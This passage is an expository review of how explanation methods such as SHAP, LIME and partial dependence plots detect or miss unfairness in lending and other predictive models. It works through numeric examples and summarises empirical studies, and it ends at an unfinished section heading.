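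Critics object that conditional values can also make a lender's use of a legitimate input look like discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a model's output may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant input such as education. In the lending example, suppose that Z recorded a missed loan payment instead of a postcode, with the same percentages in each group. The attributions would be identical, including the conditional value of −0.03 for group membership, even though most people would see a large moral difference between the two lenders.

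Another result from Frye and colleagues strengthens this objection, though they count it as an advantage. They show that as a model becomes more accurate, its conditional values increasingly describe which facts predict the outcome in the data. Group membership can therefore get a non-zero value in any accurate credit model if the groups' repayment rates differ, whatever inputs the model uses. That is a false alarm if the auditor is looking for unjustified differences, but not if the auditor only wants to know whether scores differ between groups.

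Both versions also have technical problems, which led Kumar and colleagues to call the choice a "catch-22". To calculate conditional values, an auditor must estimate how the inputs relate to each other for every possible subset of known inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The result depends on which columns the auditor includes. If the auditor in the lending example added a second column that always matched group membership, each of the two columns would get −0.02 and postcode would get −0.06. The value for group would shrink by a third even though the model hadn't changed.

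The interventional version has a different weakness. It mixes details from different people, creating applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model never saw such cases in training, so its scores for them may be meaningless, but those scores still affect the explanation. Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew which 5 of 20 inputs made a case unusual. The interventional version failed to rank those five highest in about a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had more. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

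### Ways around the dispute

Some proposed versions use causal knowledge. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits an input for both its direct effect on the score and its indirect effects through other inputs. In the lending example, group membership would still get −0.03 if belonging to group B affects where people live, while a characteristic that merely happened to be common in that postcode would get zero. The auditor has to know or assume what causes what, and a lender accused of discrimination may well contest those assumptions.

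Another approach is to look for a proxy, defined as a part of the model that both influences the output and is associated with the protected attribute. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) applies this definition to weighted-sum models and lets the analyst exempt inputs with a good justification. In the lending example, the postcode term meets both conditions and the income term meets only one. An earlier paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), leaves people to judge separately which proxies are inappropriate. This seems the most sensible division of labour, because no formula could distinguish the postcode from the missed payment when their numbers are the same.

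Even an auditor who accepts conditional values can't rely only on the value for group membership. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which scores in one group are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and scores in a second group are equally likely to be −2 or 2. Both groups average zero, so knowing someone's group doesn't change the expected score, and both versions of SHAP give group membership a value of zero. But a lender with a cut-off of 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

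Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the attributions of all the other inputs between groups instead. They train a second model to predict each person's group from those attributions. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the original model treats the groups differently. In the lending example, the attribution for postcode is −0.10 for 80% of group B and +0.10 for 80% of group A, so the second model would do much better than chance even though the attribution for group membership is zero.

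Averaging the attributions within each group is also informative. The interventional value for postcode averages −0.06 in group B and +0.06 in group A, and the difference of 0.12 equals the entire gap between the groups' average scores. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values in a related way, to measure a disparity between groups and divide it among the inputs.

These comparisons require knowing each person's group, and an auditor who knows that could compare approval rates instead. But the attributions also help find the cause, since they point to postcode and rule out income. They can also flag a model when outcomes are equal. With a cut-off of 0.55, the lending model approves half of each group, but Mougan and colleagues' method would still flag it because it works with scores. They would defend that result, since they regard equal treatment as a stricter standard than equal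 outcomes.

### When retraining changes the ranking

So far the model has been fixed, but training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the algorithm samples at each step. A number called the seed controls this randomness, and two runs with different seeds can produce equally accurate models that use correlated inputs differently.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if the order of two inputs' attributions changes between training runs. A faithful ranking matches the model's attributions, a stable ranking is the same for every training run, and a complete ranking has no ties. Suppose postcode has a larger attribution than distance to the nearest bank branch in one run, and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable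 ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

They then apply the result to audits for proxies. Their theorem applies when a proxy and a neutral input are strongly correlated, the two are about equally important on average across training runs, and the auditor examines only one trained model. The chance that the proxy ranks above the neutral input is then close to one-half, so two auditors who examined separately trained models would disagree about half the time.

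Boosted trees, a common type of model for credit data, add many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use postcode, it captures most of the information that postcode shares with branch distance, so using distance in later trees does less to reduce the remaining error. With a different random seed, the first tree might use distance instead.

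The figure is exactly one-half only when the two inputs are interchangeable. Under the paper's formula, the share of models that rank a pair in the less common order falls as the difference in average importance grows. It is 31% when the difference is half the typical variation between runs, 16% when the two are equal, and 2% when the difference is twice the variation. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the most evenly matched pairs switched order in 18% of models on average, less than half of what the formula predicted. Some pairs came close to one-half, such as two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, which had a correlation of 0.98 and switched in 48% of cases.

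Correlation between two features isn't enough on its own to make their importance ranking unstable. In data from Lending Club, an American online lender, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher. The rankings of the other correlated pairs in that dataset were also stable.

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs switched order in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, the share was 93%. One unstable pair was enough to count a dataset, so the survey doesn't show that most rankings are unreliable throughout, or that the unstable pairs involved protected attributes. The researchers think 20 models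 were too few to catch every unstable pair, in which case the true share is higher.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several correlated types of income, the main reason for refusal changed for 43% of rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models the lender used. A lender could therefore cite either salary or bonus in a refusal letter, depending on the model's random seed.

Caraker and colleagues go too far in describing the conclusion of such an audit as a coin flip if the auditor is examining one particular model. Two auditors who compute exact SHAP values for the same version of a deployed model, using the same data, will get the same ranking. If that model relies more on postcode than on branch distance, the ranking will correctly show this. But the auditor can't assume that the ranking will still hold after the lender's next update.

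The "neutral" input may itself be a proxy for group membership. In the lending example, postcode has a correlation of 0.6 with group membership, so any input that has a correlation of 0.9 with postcode must have a correlation of at least 0.19 with group membership. A model that switches from postcode to branch distance may therefore disadvantage group B almost as much as before, even though the proxy the auditor was watching now ranks lower in the attributions.

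A proxy can still receive attribution when its ranking is unstable. In tests with groups of inputs correlated at 0.95, boosted trees used the leading input only about 1.3 to 2.6 times as often as the others, depending on the depth of the trees. The lower-ranked inputs still had a substantial role, so an auditor who checked every input for a link to the protected attribute would have found them, while one who checked only the top five might have missed them. Lasso is an exception because it keeps one input from a correlated group and gives the others a weight of zero. The proxy can then disappear from the explanation, but only because the model no longer uses it.

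Caraker and colleagues propose training the model many times, usually at least 25, and averaging the SHAP values. On artificial data with correlations of 0.9, this reduced the rate of switching from 19% to 4%. It was less effective for the two tumour measurements, which still switched about 30% of the time after averaging over 25 models. An outside auditor would also need the training data and the lender's cooperation to retrain the model.

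Averaging also produces ties. If postcode and branch distance are interchangeable in training, their averages will be equal, and the auditor can report that the two are jointly important. This is useful if the auditor then examines both as possible proxies. It doesn't show which feature the lender's model relied on, because the average describes all the retrained models and the lender used only one to reject its applicants. For questions about a deployed model, the researchers therefore recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the order of the features could change.

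## Do explanations miss unfairness that arises from combinations of inputs?

Some explanations completely miss unfairness that arises from combinations of inputs. A partial dependence plot or a linear surrogate can be flat for two inputs that together lower the scores of almost everyone in one group. SHAP gives those inputs non-zero values, but it divides the joint effect between them, so the values don't show that the effect is joint. An auditor who knows each person's group can recover the disparity from the SHAP values, but could also calculate it directly from the scores.

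### Two inputs that matter only together

Suppose that X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, like two coin flips. Half of group A and half of group B have X1 = 1, and the same goes for X2. But the two inputs match for 90% of B and only 10% of A. This is a looser version of the earlier example in which people's town and side of the river together revealed their group exactly. The groups are equal in size, and the model computes

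score = 0.6 − 0.4 × [1 if X1 = X2, otherwise 0]

| X1, X2 | Score | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% | 45% |
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | 5% | 45% |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 45% | 5% |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 45% | 5% |

The mean score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56 in group A, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 in group B. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve 90% of A and 10% of B. Yet neither input is correlated with group, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time for proxies would find none.

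### How averaging flattens the curve

For a model f and N people, the height of the partial dependence plot for X1 at the value x is:

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, other inputs of person i)

If the analyst sets X1 to 1 for everyone, the half with X2 = 1 score 0.2 and the other half score 0.6, for an average of 0.4. Setting X1 to 0 swaps the two scores, so the average is still 0.4 and the plot for X1 is flat. The plot for X2 is flat at 0.4 for the same reason.

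Drawing a separate plot for each group doesn't reveal the unfairness. Half of each group has X2 = 1, so both plots are flat at 0.4. Making the plots removes the relationship between X1 and X2, which is the only difference between the groups.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) demonstrated the problem with a model trained on 1,000 simulated cases. Raising one input lowered the outcome if a second input was negative and raised it equally steeply otherwise. The partial dependence plot for the first input suggested it had no meaningful effect. They also trained a model on Boston house prices, and the plot for home age was largely flat. But the model tended to predict higher prices for older homes in areas where homes had many rooms, and lower prices for them elsewhere.

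### What a straight line leaves out

A linear surrogate fitted to all the cases in the matching example does no better. The average score is 0.4 whether X1 is 0 or 1, and the same is true of X2, so the best fit gives both inputs a slope of zero and predicts 0.4 for everyone.

LIME fits its line around one applicant instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

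Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the applicant, and D is the copy's distance from the applicant. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of inputs in the explanation. The width σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

Suppose an applicant's two inputs match, and LIME generates all four combinations of inputs equally often. If it gives a copy with one changed input a third of the weight of an unchanged copy, and a copy with two changed inputs a ninth, the best-fitting line gives each of the applicant's two values a coefficient of −0.2.

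| Copy of the applicant | Model's score | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| One input changed | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Both inputs changed | 0.20 | 0.65 |

LIME detects an effect here, but a straight line can't represent its shape. The explanation implies that the applicant would gain most by changing both inputs, but that would leave the score at 0.2.

The result also depends on σ. If all copies had equal weight, both slopes would be zero again. Gaudel et al. (2022) point out in *s-LIME* that LIME's tabular version sets the width to 0.75 without explanation. When they reduced it to 0.1 on a wine dataset, LIME's weights all became zero. They also found that the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the model's output among the altered copies.

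Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness and showing the estimate to the user, which is sensible because a poorly fitting explanation looks the same as a well-fitting one. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that, in the tabular version, the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even when the original model is linear.

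### How SHAP divides a joint effect

When an applicant's two inputs match, learning either one first leaves the expected score at 0.4, and learning the other lowers it to 0.2, so whichever input comes second gets the whole −0.2. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each input −0.1. When the inputs differ, each gets +0.1.

These values are more informative than a flat plot, since both inputs would appear in an importance ranking with an average absolute value of 0.1. But a single applicant's chart would look the same if each input had independently lowered the score by 0.1. The analyst would have to compare applicants to find a sign of the interaction, which is that X1 = 1 contributes −0.1 for some and +0.1 for others.

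*InstaSHAP* (2025) states that the Shapley value divides each pure interaction equally among the inputs involved. An example in *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows how this can mislead. The model is X1 + 2 × X2 × X3, the inputs are independent with averages of zero, and all three equal 1 for the person in question. Each input gets an attribution of 1, but changing X2 or X3 would have twice the effect of changing X1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are conceptually limited for models that don't simply add up the effects of their inputs, even when the inputs are independent.

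The equal division matches many people's intuition. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people about a model in which having both a cough and a fever raised a patient's risk score from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms, the participants most often chose an equal split. But they already knew that the effect was joint, which someone who sees only the 30 points assigned to each symptom would not know.

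To supply this information, Lundberg and his co-authors proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate the effect of a pair from each input's own effect. With two inputs, each gets half of the joint effect:

Φ₁₂ = ½ × [v(both) − v(X1 alone) − v(X2 alone) + v(neither)]

For matching inputs this is ½ × (0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4) = −0.1, so the pair's total is −0.2. Each input's own effect is its SHAP value minus its half of the interaction, or −0.1 − (−0.1) = 0, so the whole effect comes from the two inputs together. With more inputs, the method takes a weighted average of the same difference over every subset of the other inputs.

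### Splitting the values by group

As with postcode in the lending example, averaging the SHAP values within each group reveals the disparity. X1's average value is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.08 in group A and −0.08 in group B. The difference is 0.16 for X1 and the same for X2, so the total is 0.32, which equals the gap between the groups' mean scores (0.56 − 0.24).

The two totals always agree. Each person's attributions add up to their score minus the overall average, and that average is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's:

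Σ [mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B] = mean score in A − mean score in B

The auditor therefore needs the group labels to detect the unfairness. Each input has a SHAP value of −0.1 for half of the applicants and +0.1 for the other half, and the auditor can't tell from these values alone which half contains most of group B. An auditor who has the labels can subtract one group's mean score from the other's and get 0.32 without computing any SHAP values.

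SHAP adds a breakdown of the gap by input. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's own documentation, recommends this use. In its simulation of 10,000 loan applicants, the data understate women's incomes, and the breakdown correctly traces the resulting disparity to reported income. But the documentation warns that the breakdown would look the same if women really did earn less.

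The breakdown can also reveal biases that a comparison of average scores misses because they cancel out. In another of the documentation's scenarios, errors in women's job histories and in their recorded defaults push their scores in opposite directions, leaving no measurable difference between the average scores of men and women. The breakdown shows both biases, though it still requires knowing everyone's sex.

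These scenarios provide little evidence about combinations of inputs. The demonstration model adds up decision trees that each split the data only once, so it can't contain interactions. For the matching inputs, the same kind of chart would show two bars of 0.16 each, which look like two separate problems. Removing X2 would eliminate the gap, because X1 alone carries no information about group, but a developer reading the chart might expect the removal to only halve it.

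*Shapley meets Rawls* considers a stricter condition, that a classifier be fair on every subset of its inputs. A model that used only X1 or only X2 would treat the two groups alike, and only a model that used both could treat them differently.

### Searching for interactions

Goldstein and colleagues address misleading averages by drawing the individual curves behind them, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how one person's score would change as the analyst varied a single input. In the matching example, the ICE curves for X1 fall from 0.6 to 0.2 for people with X2 = 1 and rise from 0.2 to 0.6 for everyone else. An analyst would see that X1 matters and that its effect depends on something else.

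But colouring the curves by group wouldn't expose the disparity, because in each group half of the curves rise and half fall. The groups differ in where people are on their curves. Goldstein and colleagues mark each person's actual value with a dot. In this example, 90% of B's dots would be at the low end and 90% of A's at the high end.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) notes that ICE curves don't identify the other input in an interaction, and suggests a partial dependence plot of two inputs at once to find it. For X1 and X2, this plot would show the model's full rule, with heights of 0.2 and 0.6. The paper also describes the H-statistic, which measures how much such a plot differs from the sum of the two single-input plots. A newer method, *REPID* (2022), plots an input's effect separately for regions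 of the data where interactions distort it less.

The analyst still has to find the right pair. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. If the analyst tested every set of three for a link to group membership at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 8,000 false alarms.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for pairs. The algorithm from Lundberg et al. takes 0.08 seconds to compute ordinary SHAP values for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs. Computing interaction values multiplies that time by roughly the number of inputs, so it would take about ten seconds per applicant.

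Checking pairs of inputs isn't enough if three inputs matter only together. Suppose the score is 0.2 when an odd number of three coin-flip inputs equal 1, and 0.6 otherwise. Every two-input plot is flat. For a person who scores 0.2, SHAP interaction values give each pair a joint effect of −0.1 and each input a separate effect of about +0.03. These effects correctly add up to −0.2, the difference between the person's score and the average, but no input or pair has any effect by itself.

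*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to n inputs. When n equals the total number of inputs, they reproduce the model's output exactly, but the explanation then has a term for every possible combination of inputs.

An auditor with group labels can take a shortcut by training a second model to predict group from all the inputs at once, as Ceccon and colleagues did to measure the strength of proxies. In the matching example, a flexible model would predict group correctly for 90% of people, while a linear model would do no better than chance.

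*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) points out that a decision can also look fair on each personal characteristic separately but be unfair to people with a particular combination of them. A lender could approve women and men at equal rates, and two ethnic groups at equal rates, yet reject most women in one of those groups. Comparing outcomes by sex and by ethnicity separately would miss this, just as a flat plot misses the matching inputs.

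### When explanations fit one group less well

A surrogate may oversimplify a model more for some people than for others. With a cut-off of 0.5, the flat surrogate in the matching example rejects everyone, so it gives the same decision as the model for 90% of group B but only 10% of group A.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such fidelity gaps in four public datasets. They trained a logistic regression (a weighted-sum model) and a neural network on each, and explained both with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates for the whole model: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. They then measured how often each explanation's prediction agreed with the model's decision. For LIME, the average gaps between groups, in percentage points, were:

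| Outcome predicted | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The gaps were larger for neural networks, as expected from a method that fits straight lines. For the two whole-model surrogates, the gaps ranged from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The group with the worse explanations wasn't always the minority. On Adult, that group was 6.9 points below the overall average, a third of the 20.6-point gap between groups. It must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the data, which is men's share.

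SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every input, because its values add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as people often do to make charts readable. Perfect fidelity in this sense is of limited value, because SHAP's values for the matching inputs also add up exactly but don't show that the effect comes from the inputs in combination.

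Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how a surrogate's fidelity affects a fairness audit that relies on it. The surrogate's gap between groups differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where the error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. In the matching example, the surrogate's 0.4 is on average 0.16 too low for A and 0.16 too high for B. The difference of 0.32 equals the model's entire disparity, so the surrogate shows no gap.

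The signs of the errors matter here because the surrogate is wrong by 0.2 for every individual. An auditor who compared the average size of the errors would find no fidelity gap.

Attempts to reduce the gaps in agreement had mixed results. Giving extra weight to cases that a first version of LIME got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data mostly didn't help. In the intensive-care data, using only ten inputs that revealed almost nothing about sex cut the gaps to 0.6 points or less, which suggests that proxies contribute to the problem.

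*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) studied six explanation methods on three other datasets, covering students, criminal defendants and German borrowers. It compared several aspects of explanation quality between groups, including fidelity and whether similar people get similar explanations. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about eight.

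SHAP did worse than LIME in Dai and colleagues' tests, with significant differences in 30% of comparisons, compared with 11% for LIME. This doesn't contradict Balagopalan and colleagues, because the two teams measured fidelity differently. Dai and colleagues mainly measured how much the model's output changed when they slightly altered every input outside the explanation's top five. SHAP values can add up perfectly and still fail this test if the sixth and seventh inputs matter more for one group.

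In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes of such gaps by training models on simulated data and explaining them with LIME. Having few training cases from one group made little difference, and the gaps were at most 1.6 points. The largest gaps appeared when an input interacted with group membership, meaning that it affected the outcome differently in each group. When they strengthened this interaction from moderate to high, the gap for one neural network rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points, while the gaps for logistic regression stayed below 1 point.

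On the Adult data, they found gaps of about 5 to 8 points, far below the 20.6 that Balagopalan and colleagues reported for a neural network on the same records. A fidelity gap evidently depends on how researchers train the model and set up LIME, so they need to measure it separately for each system. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) list this kind of mismatch between explanation and model as one of three causes of unequal explanations. The other two are differences in how the data represent each group and in how easily people can act on the explanations.

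A fidelity gap isn't evidence that the model itself is unfair. In the intensive-care data, the average predictions of Balagopalan and colleagues' logistic regression differed by only about 1 percentage point between men and women. Yet the fidelity gap between the sexes was 8.1 points when they measured how well the decision tree reproduced the model's ranking of patients instead of its yes-or-no decisions.

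## How well do explanation methods detect bias that researchers know is there?

Researchers have mostly been optimistic about using explanations to find unfairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles on the subject and sorts their statements into seven typical claims. Its appendix lists the articles that support or criticise each claim, and some do both.

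| Claim about explanations | Articles in support | Critical articles |
|---|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | 17 | 2 |
| They let people report on formal measures of fairness | 61 | 10 |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | 44 | 2 |
| They let people reduce unfairness | 39 | 2 |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | 48 | 39 |
| They make people see a system as fairer | 22 | 7 |
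| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | 21 | 2 |

These numbers show how many articles make a claim. Deck and colleagues don't calculate how often the evidence supports it. Of the 175 articles, 84 tested a method on data, 29 studied people, and 76 contributed arguments, frameworks or literature reviews. Some articles did more than one of these.

The most popular claim also matters most for an audit. Some of the articles that make it treat a low importance for sex or race as a guarantee of equal approval rates. Deck and colleagues reject this because proxies can produce a disparity even when sex and race themselves have low importance. They also reject the converse, that equal rates require low importance. Suppose an admissions test understates the ability of group B by ten points because its members can't afford to retake the test. A college that adds ten points for members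 of B gives group membership a large role in its model, but admits equally able people from both groups at the same rate.

Experiments on models with a known bias or a measured disparity have produced more mixed results than the survey's totals. Explanations usually reveal when a model directly uses a protected attribute, but they are much less reliable at revealing proxies for one or biases that nobody thought to look for.

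### When the protected attribute is an input

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, argued that discrimination should be visible in the SHAP values of the protected attribute. They tested the idea on Compas, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained boosted trees to imitate its low-risk ratings, with race among the inputs. For comparison, they shuffled the race column so that it carried no information.

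Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for shuffled race. Being White raised a defendant's chance of a low-risk rating, and being Black lowered it. Jain and colleagues then compared the two groups' SHAP values for race using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other. Among defendants who had not reoffended, the distance was 0.100, compared with 0.012 for shuffled race. Among those who had, it was 0.110, compared with 0.010.

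The shuffled column is the best part of this design because it shows how large a SHAP value can arise by chance. But the result applies only to the boosted trees that imitate Compas, not to Compas itself. If Compas used facts about defendants that correlate with race and were missing from the dataset, the trees could have used race as a substitute, which would give race a sizeable SHAP value even if Compas never used it.

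In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with measured disparities. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on the Adult records and 2023 census data from California and Louisiana to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For people with a favourable prediction, they averaged the LIME and SHAP values of sex and race within each group and took the difference between groups. A positive difference means the attribute favoured men or White people.

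| Dataset and attribute | Gap in favourable predictions (percentage points) | LIME difference | SHAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, sex | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| Adult, race | 9.9 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 13.7 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

All six gaps favoured men or White people and were statistically significant. For sex, both methods got the direction of the gap right every time and gave their highest values in Louisiana, where the gap was largest. The results for race were much less consistent. California's racial gap was larger than its sex gap, yet SHAP showed no difference for race. On the Adult dataset, the SHAP difference for race had the wrong sign.

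An auditor who flagged any difference of at least 0.05 in favour of men or White people would catch three of the six disparities with SHAP and four with LIME. This table can't provide a false-alarm rate because every model in it had a disparity.

The misses may be partly due to the study's design. Papanikou and colleagues explained predictions for only 100 people per group for each type of outcome, or 50 in Louisiana. These averages also cover only people with favourable predictions, so they leave out anyone who was denied one because of their race. Other inputs, such as place of birth, may also have accounted for part of the racial gap.

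Counterfactual explanations gave a clearer signal. The researchers used DiCE, a method that searches for small changes that would reverse a prediction, and allowed it to change any input, including race and sex. In the California dataset, where SHAP showed nothing, DiCE changed race 52 percentage points more often for Black people with unfavourable predictions than for White people, and in the other two datasets the difference was more than 60 points. For sex, the differences ranged from 10 to 43 points. These results suggest bias but don't prove it, because a counterfactual that changes race along with other inputs doesn't show that changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. In the Adult dataset, nearly every counterfactual also changed marital status and family relationship.

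The way an analyst averages attribution values can also hide bias. On the Adult dataset, the mean absolute LIME value of sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed averages showed that sex raised men's scores and lowered women's. The usual importance ranking ignores signs, so an auditor who relied on it would have learned that sex affected the scores but not which group it disadvantaged.

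Papanikou and colleagues also tested whether the rankings were faithful to the model. When they replaced inputs with their average values, starting with those ranked most important, the model's confidence fell faster than when they replaced inputs in random order. This is good evidence that the methods identify inputs the model relies on, but not that they detect bias, because explanations of a fair model would pass the same test.

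The simplest approach is to change the protected attributes and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that such a method tracked the disparity between groups on two real datasets and identified biased decisions far better than a baseline that used only group membership. When the researchers used attributions to correct the scores, the ratio of selection rates improved but did not reach parity, because inputs that measured merit also carried information about the protected attributes.

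### When only proxies remain

Papanikou and colleagues retrained their models without sex, and then without race. Most of the disparities shrank, but all of them persisted:

| Dataset | Sex gap before and after removing sex (points) | Race gap before and after removing race (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.5 → 15.2 | 9.9 → 10.2 |
| California | 10.8 → 6.4 | 13.7 → 12.4 |
| Louisiana | 25.6 → 12.9 | 26.1 → 15.5 |

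In the Adult model without sex as an input, the SHAP values of marital status and relationship rose. Both inputs correlate strongly with sex, so the explanations reflected the shift from using sex directly to using proxies. But Papanikou and colleagues could recognise this shift because they had the earlier model for comparison and had measured the correlations. An auditor who saw only the second model would find that marital status and relationship were important, but would have no sign that either had replaced another input.

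*FairLint-DL*'s result on Adult, mentioned earlier, shows the starkest contrast between an attribution and an outcome. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age, yet the outcome ratio between racial groups was 56.4%. Interventional SHAP automatically gives zero importance to an unused input, but that does not explain the low value here, because race was an input to this network.

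These values are small, which supports the paper's suggestion that the disparity came mainly through proxies. They are in log-odds, where a change of 0.010 moves a probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Even if the whole effect fell on a tenth of the people, their average value would be 0.10, which would move their average probability by at most 2.5 points. Papanikou and colleagues measured a racial gap of about 10 points on the same dataset, though with a different type of model. Direct use of race probably can't account for most of a gap that size.

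The 56.4% ratio is rough because it comes from 500 test cases and the tool splits every protected attribute into two groups, even though the race column has five categories.

*FairLint-DL* also includes a test for discrimination against individuals, which seems prone to false alarms. The tool varies a person's protected attributes, averages the model's predictions and calculates the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty. It flags anyone above 0.1 bits. It would therefore flag anyone whose predicted chance of a favourable outcome was between about 1.3% and 98.7%, even if the model ignored the protected attributes. That may explain why the tool flagged every person it examined in a set of German credit records, even though varying the protected attributes pushed the ratio of predicted chances below four-fifths for only 3.5% of them.

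### Predicting group membership from attributions

An auditor with group labels can use attributions more effectively by training a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector that Mougan and colleagues proposed. Jain and colleagues had suggested a shortcut of treating a near-zero attribution for the protected attribute as a sign of equal outcomes.

Mougan and colleagues prove that this shortcut works in one special case, a weighted-sum model whose inputs are all independent. The SHAP value of the protected attribute Z is then β(z − average of Z), where β is the attribute's weight in the model and z is a person's value of Z. This SHAP value is zero for everyone only if β is zero. In that case, the model's score depends only on inputs that are independent of Z, so its distribution is the same in every group.

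The shortcut fails once inputs are correlated. The proof uses the example given earlier, in which one group's scores are −1 or 1 and the other's are −2 or 2. The model uses a single input X, and group membership Z depends on the size of X but not its sign. Interventional SHAP gives Z zero because the model doesn't use it. For conditional SHAP, with v as the expected score given what the analyst knows:

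φ(Z) = ½ × [v(Z) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(X and Z) − v(X)]

The second bracket is zero because X alone determines the score. The first is the group's average score minus the overall average, and it is also zero because positive and negative scores cancel in both averages. Z therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero for every person, even though the two groups' scores differ.

A second proof supports using the full set of attributions. If the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, their sums must have the same distribution too, and so must the scores. Any difference between the groups' score distributions therefore means that the distributions of their attributions also differ. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of explanations as detectors, but it guarantees only that the difference in attributions exists, and someone still has to train an inspector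 that can find it.

Mougan and colleagues score the inspector on the same scale that Ceccon and colleagues used to measure the strength of proxies. If the attributions carry no information about group, any inspector will score 0.5 on average. A score reliably above 0.5 on new data is good evidence that the attributions differ between groups. A score near 0.5 doesn't rule out a difference, because the inspector may have been too simple or had too little data.

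Attributions can make it easier for an inspector to predict group. In the earlier example with two inputs, a linear model couldn't predict group from the inputs, but a linear inspector trained on their SHAP values would be right for 90% of people, because the sign of those values shows whether the inputs match. But a linear model that used only the original score would be just as accurate.

The inspector can also flag a model whose scores have the same distribution in both groups. In one of the paper's examples, the model adds two inputs. The first averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the second does the reverse. The totals therefore have identical distributions, but Ferrara counts this as unequal treatment because opposite biases have cancelled out.

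The method needs each person's group in the data used to train and test the inspector, even if the original model never had it.

### Tracing a disparity in credit models

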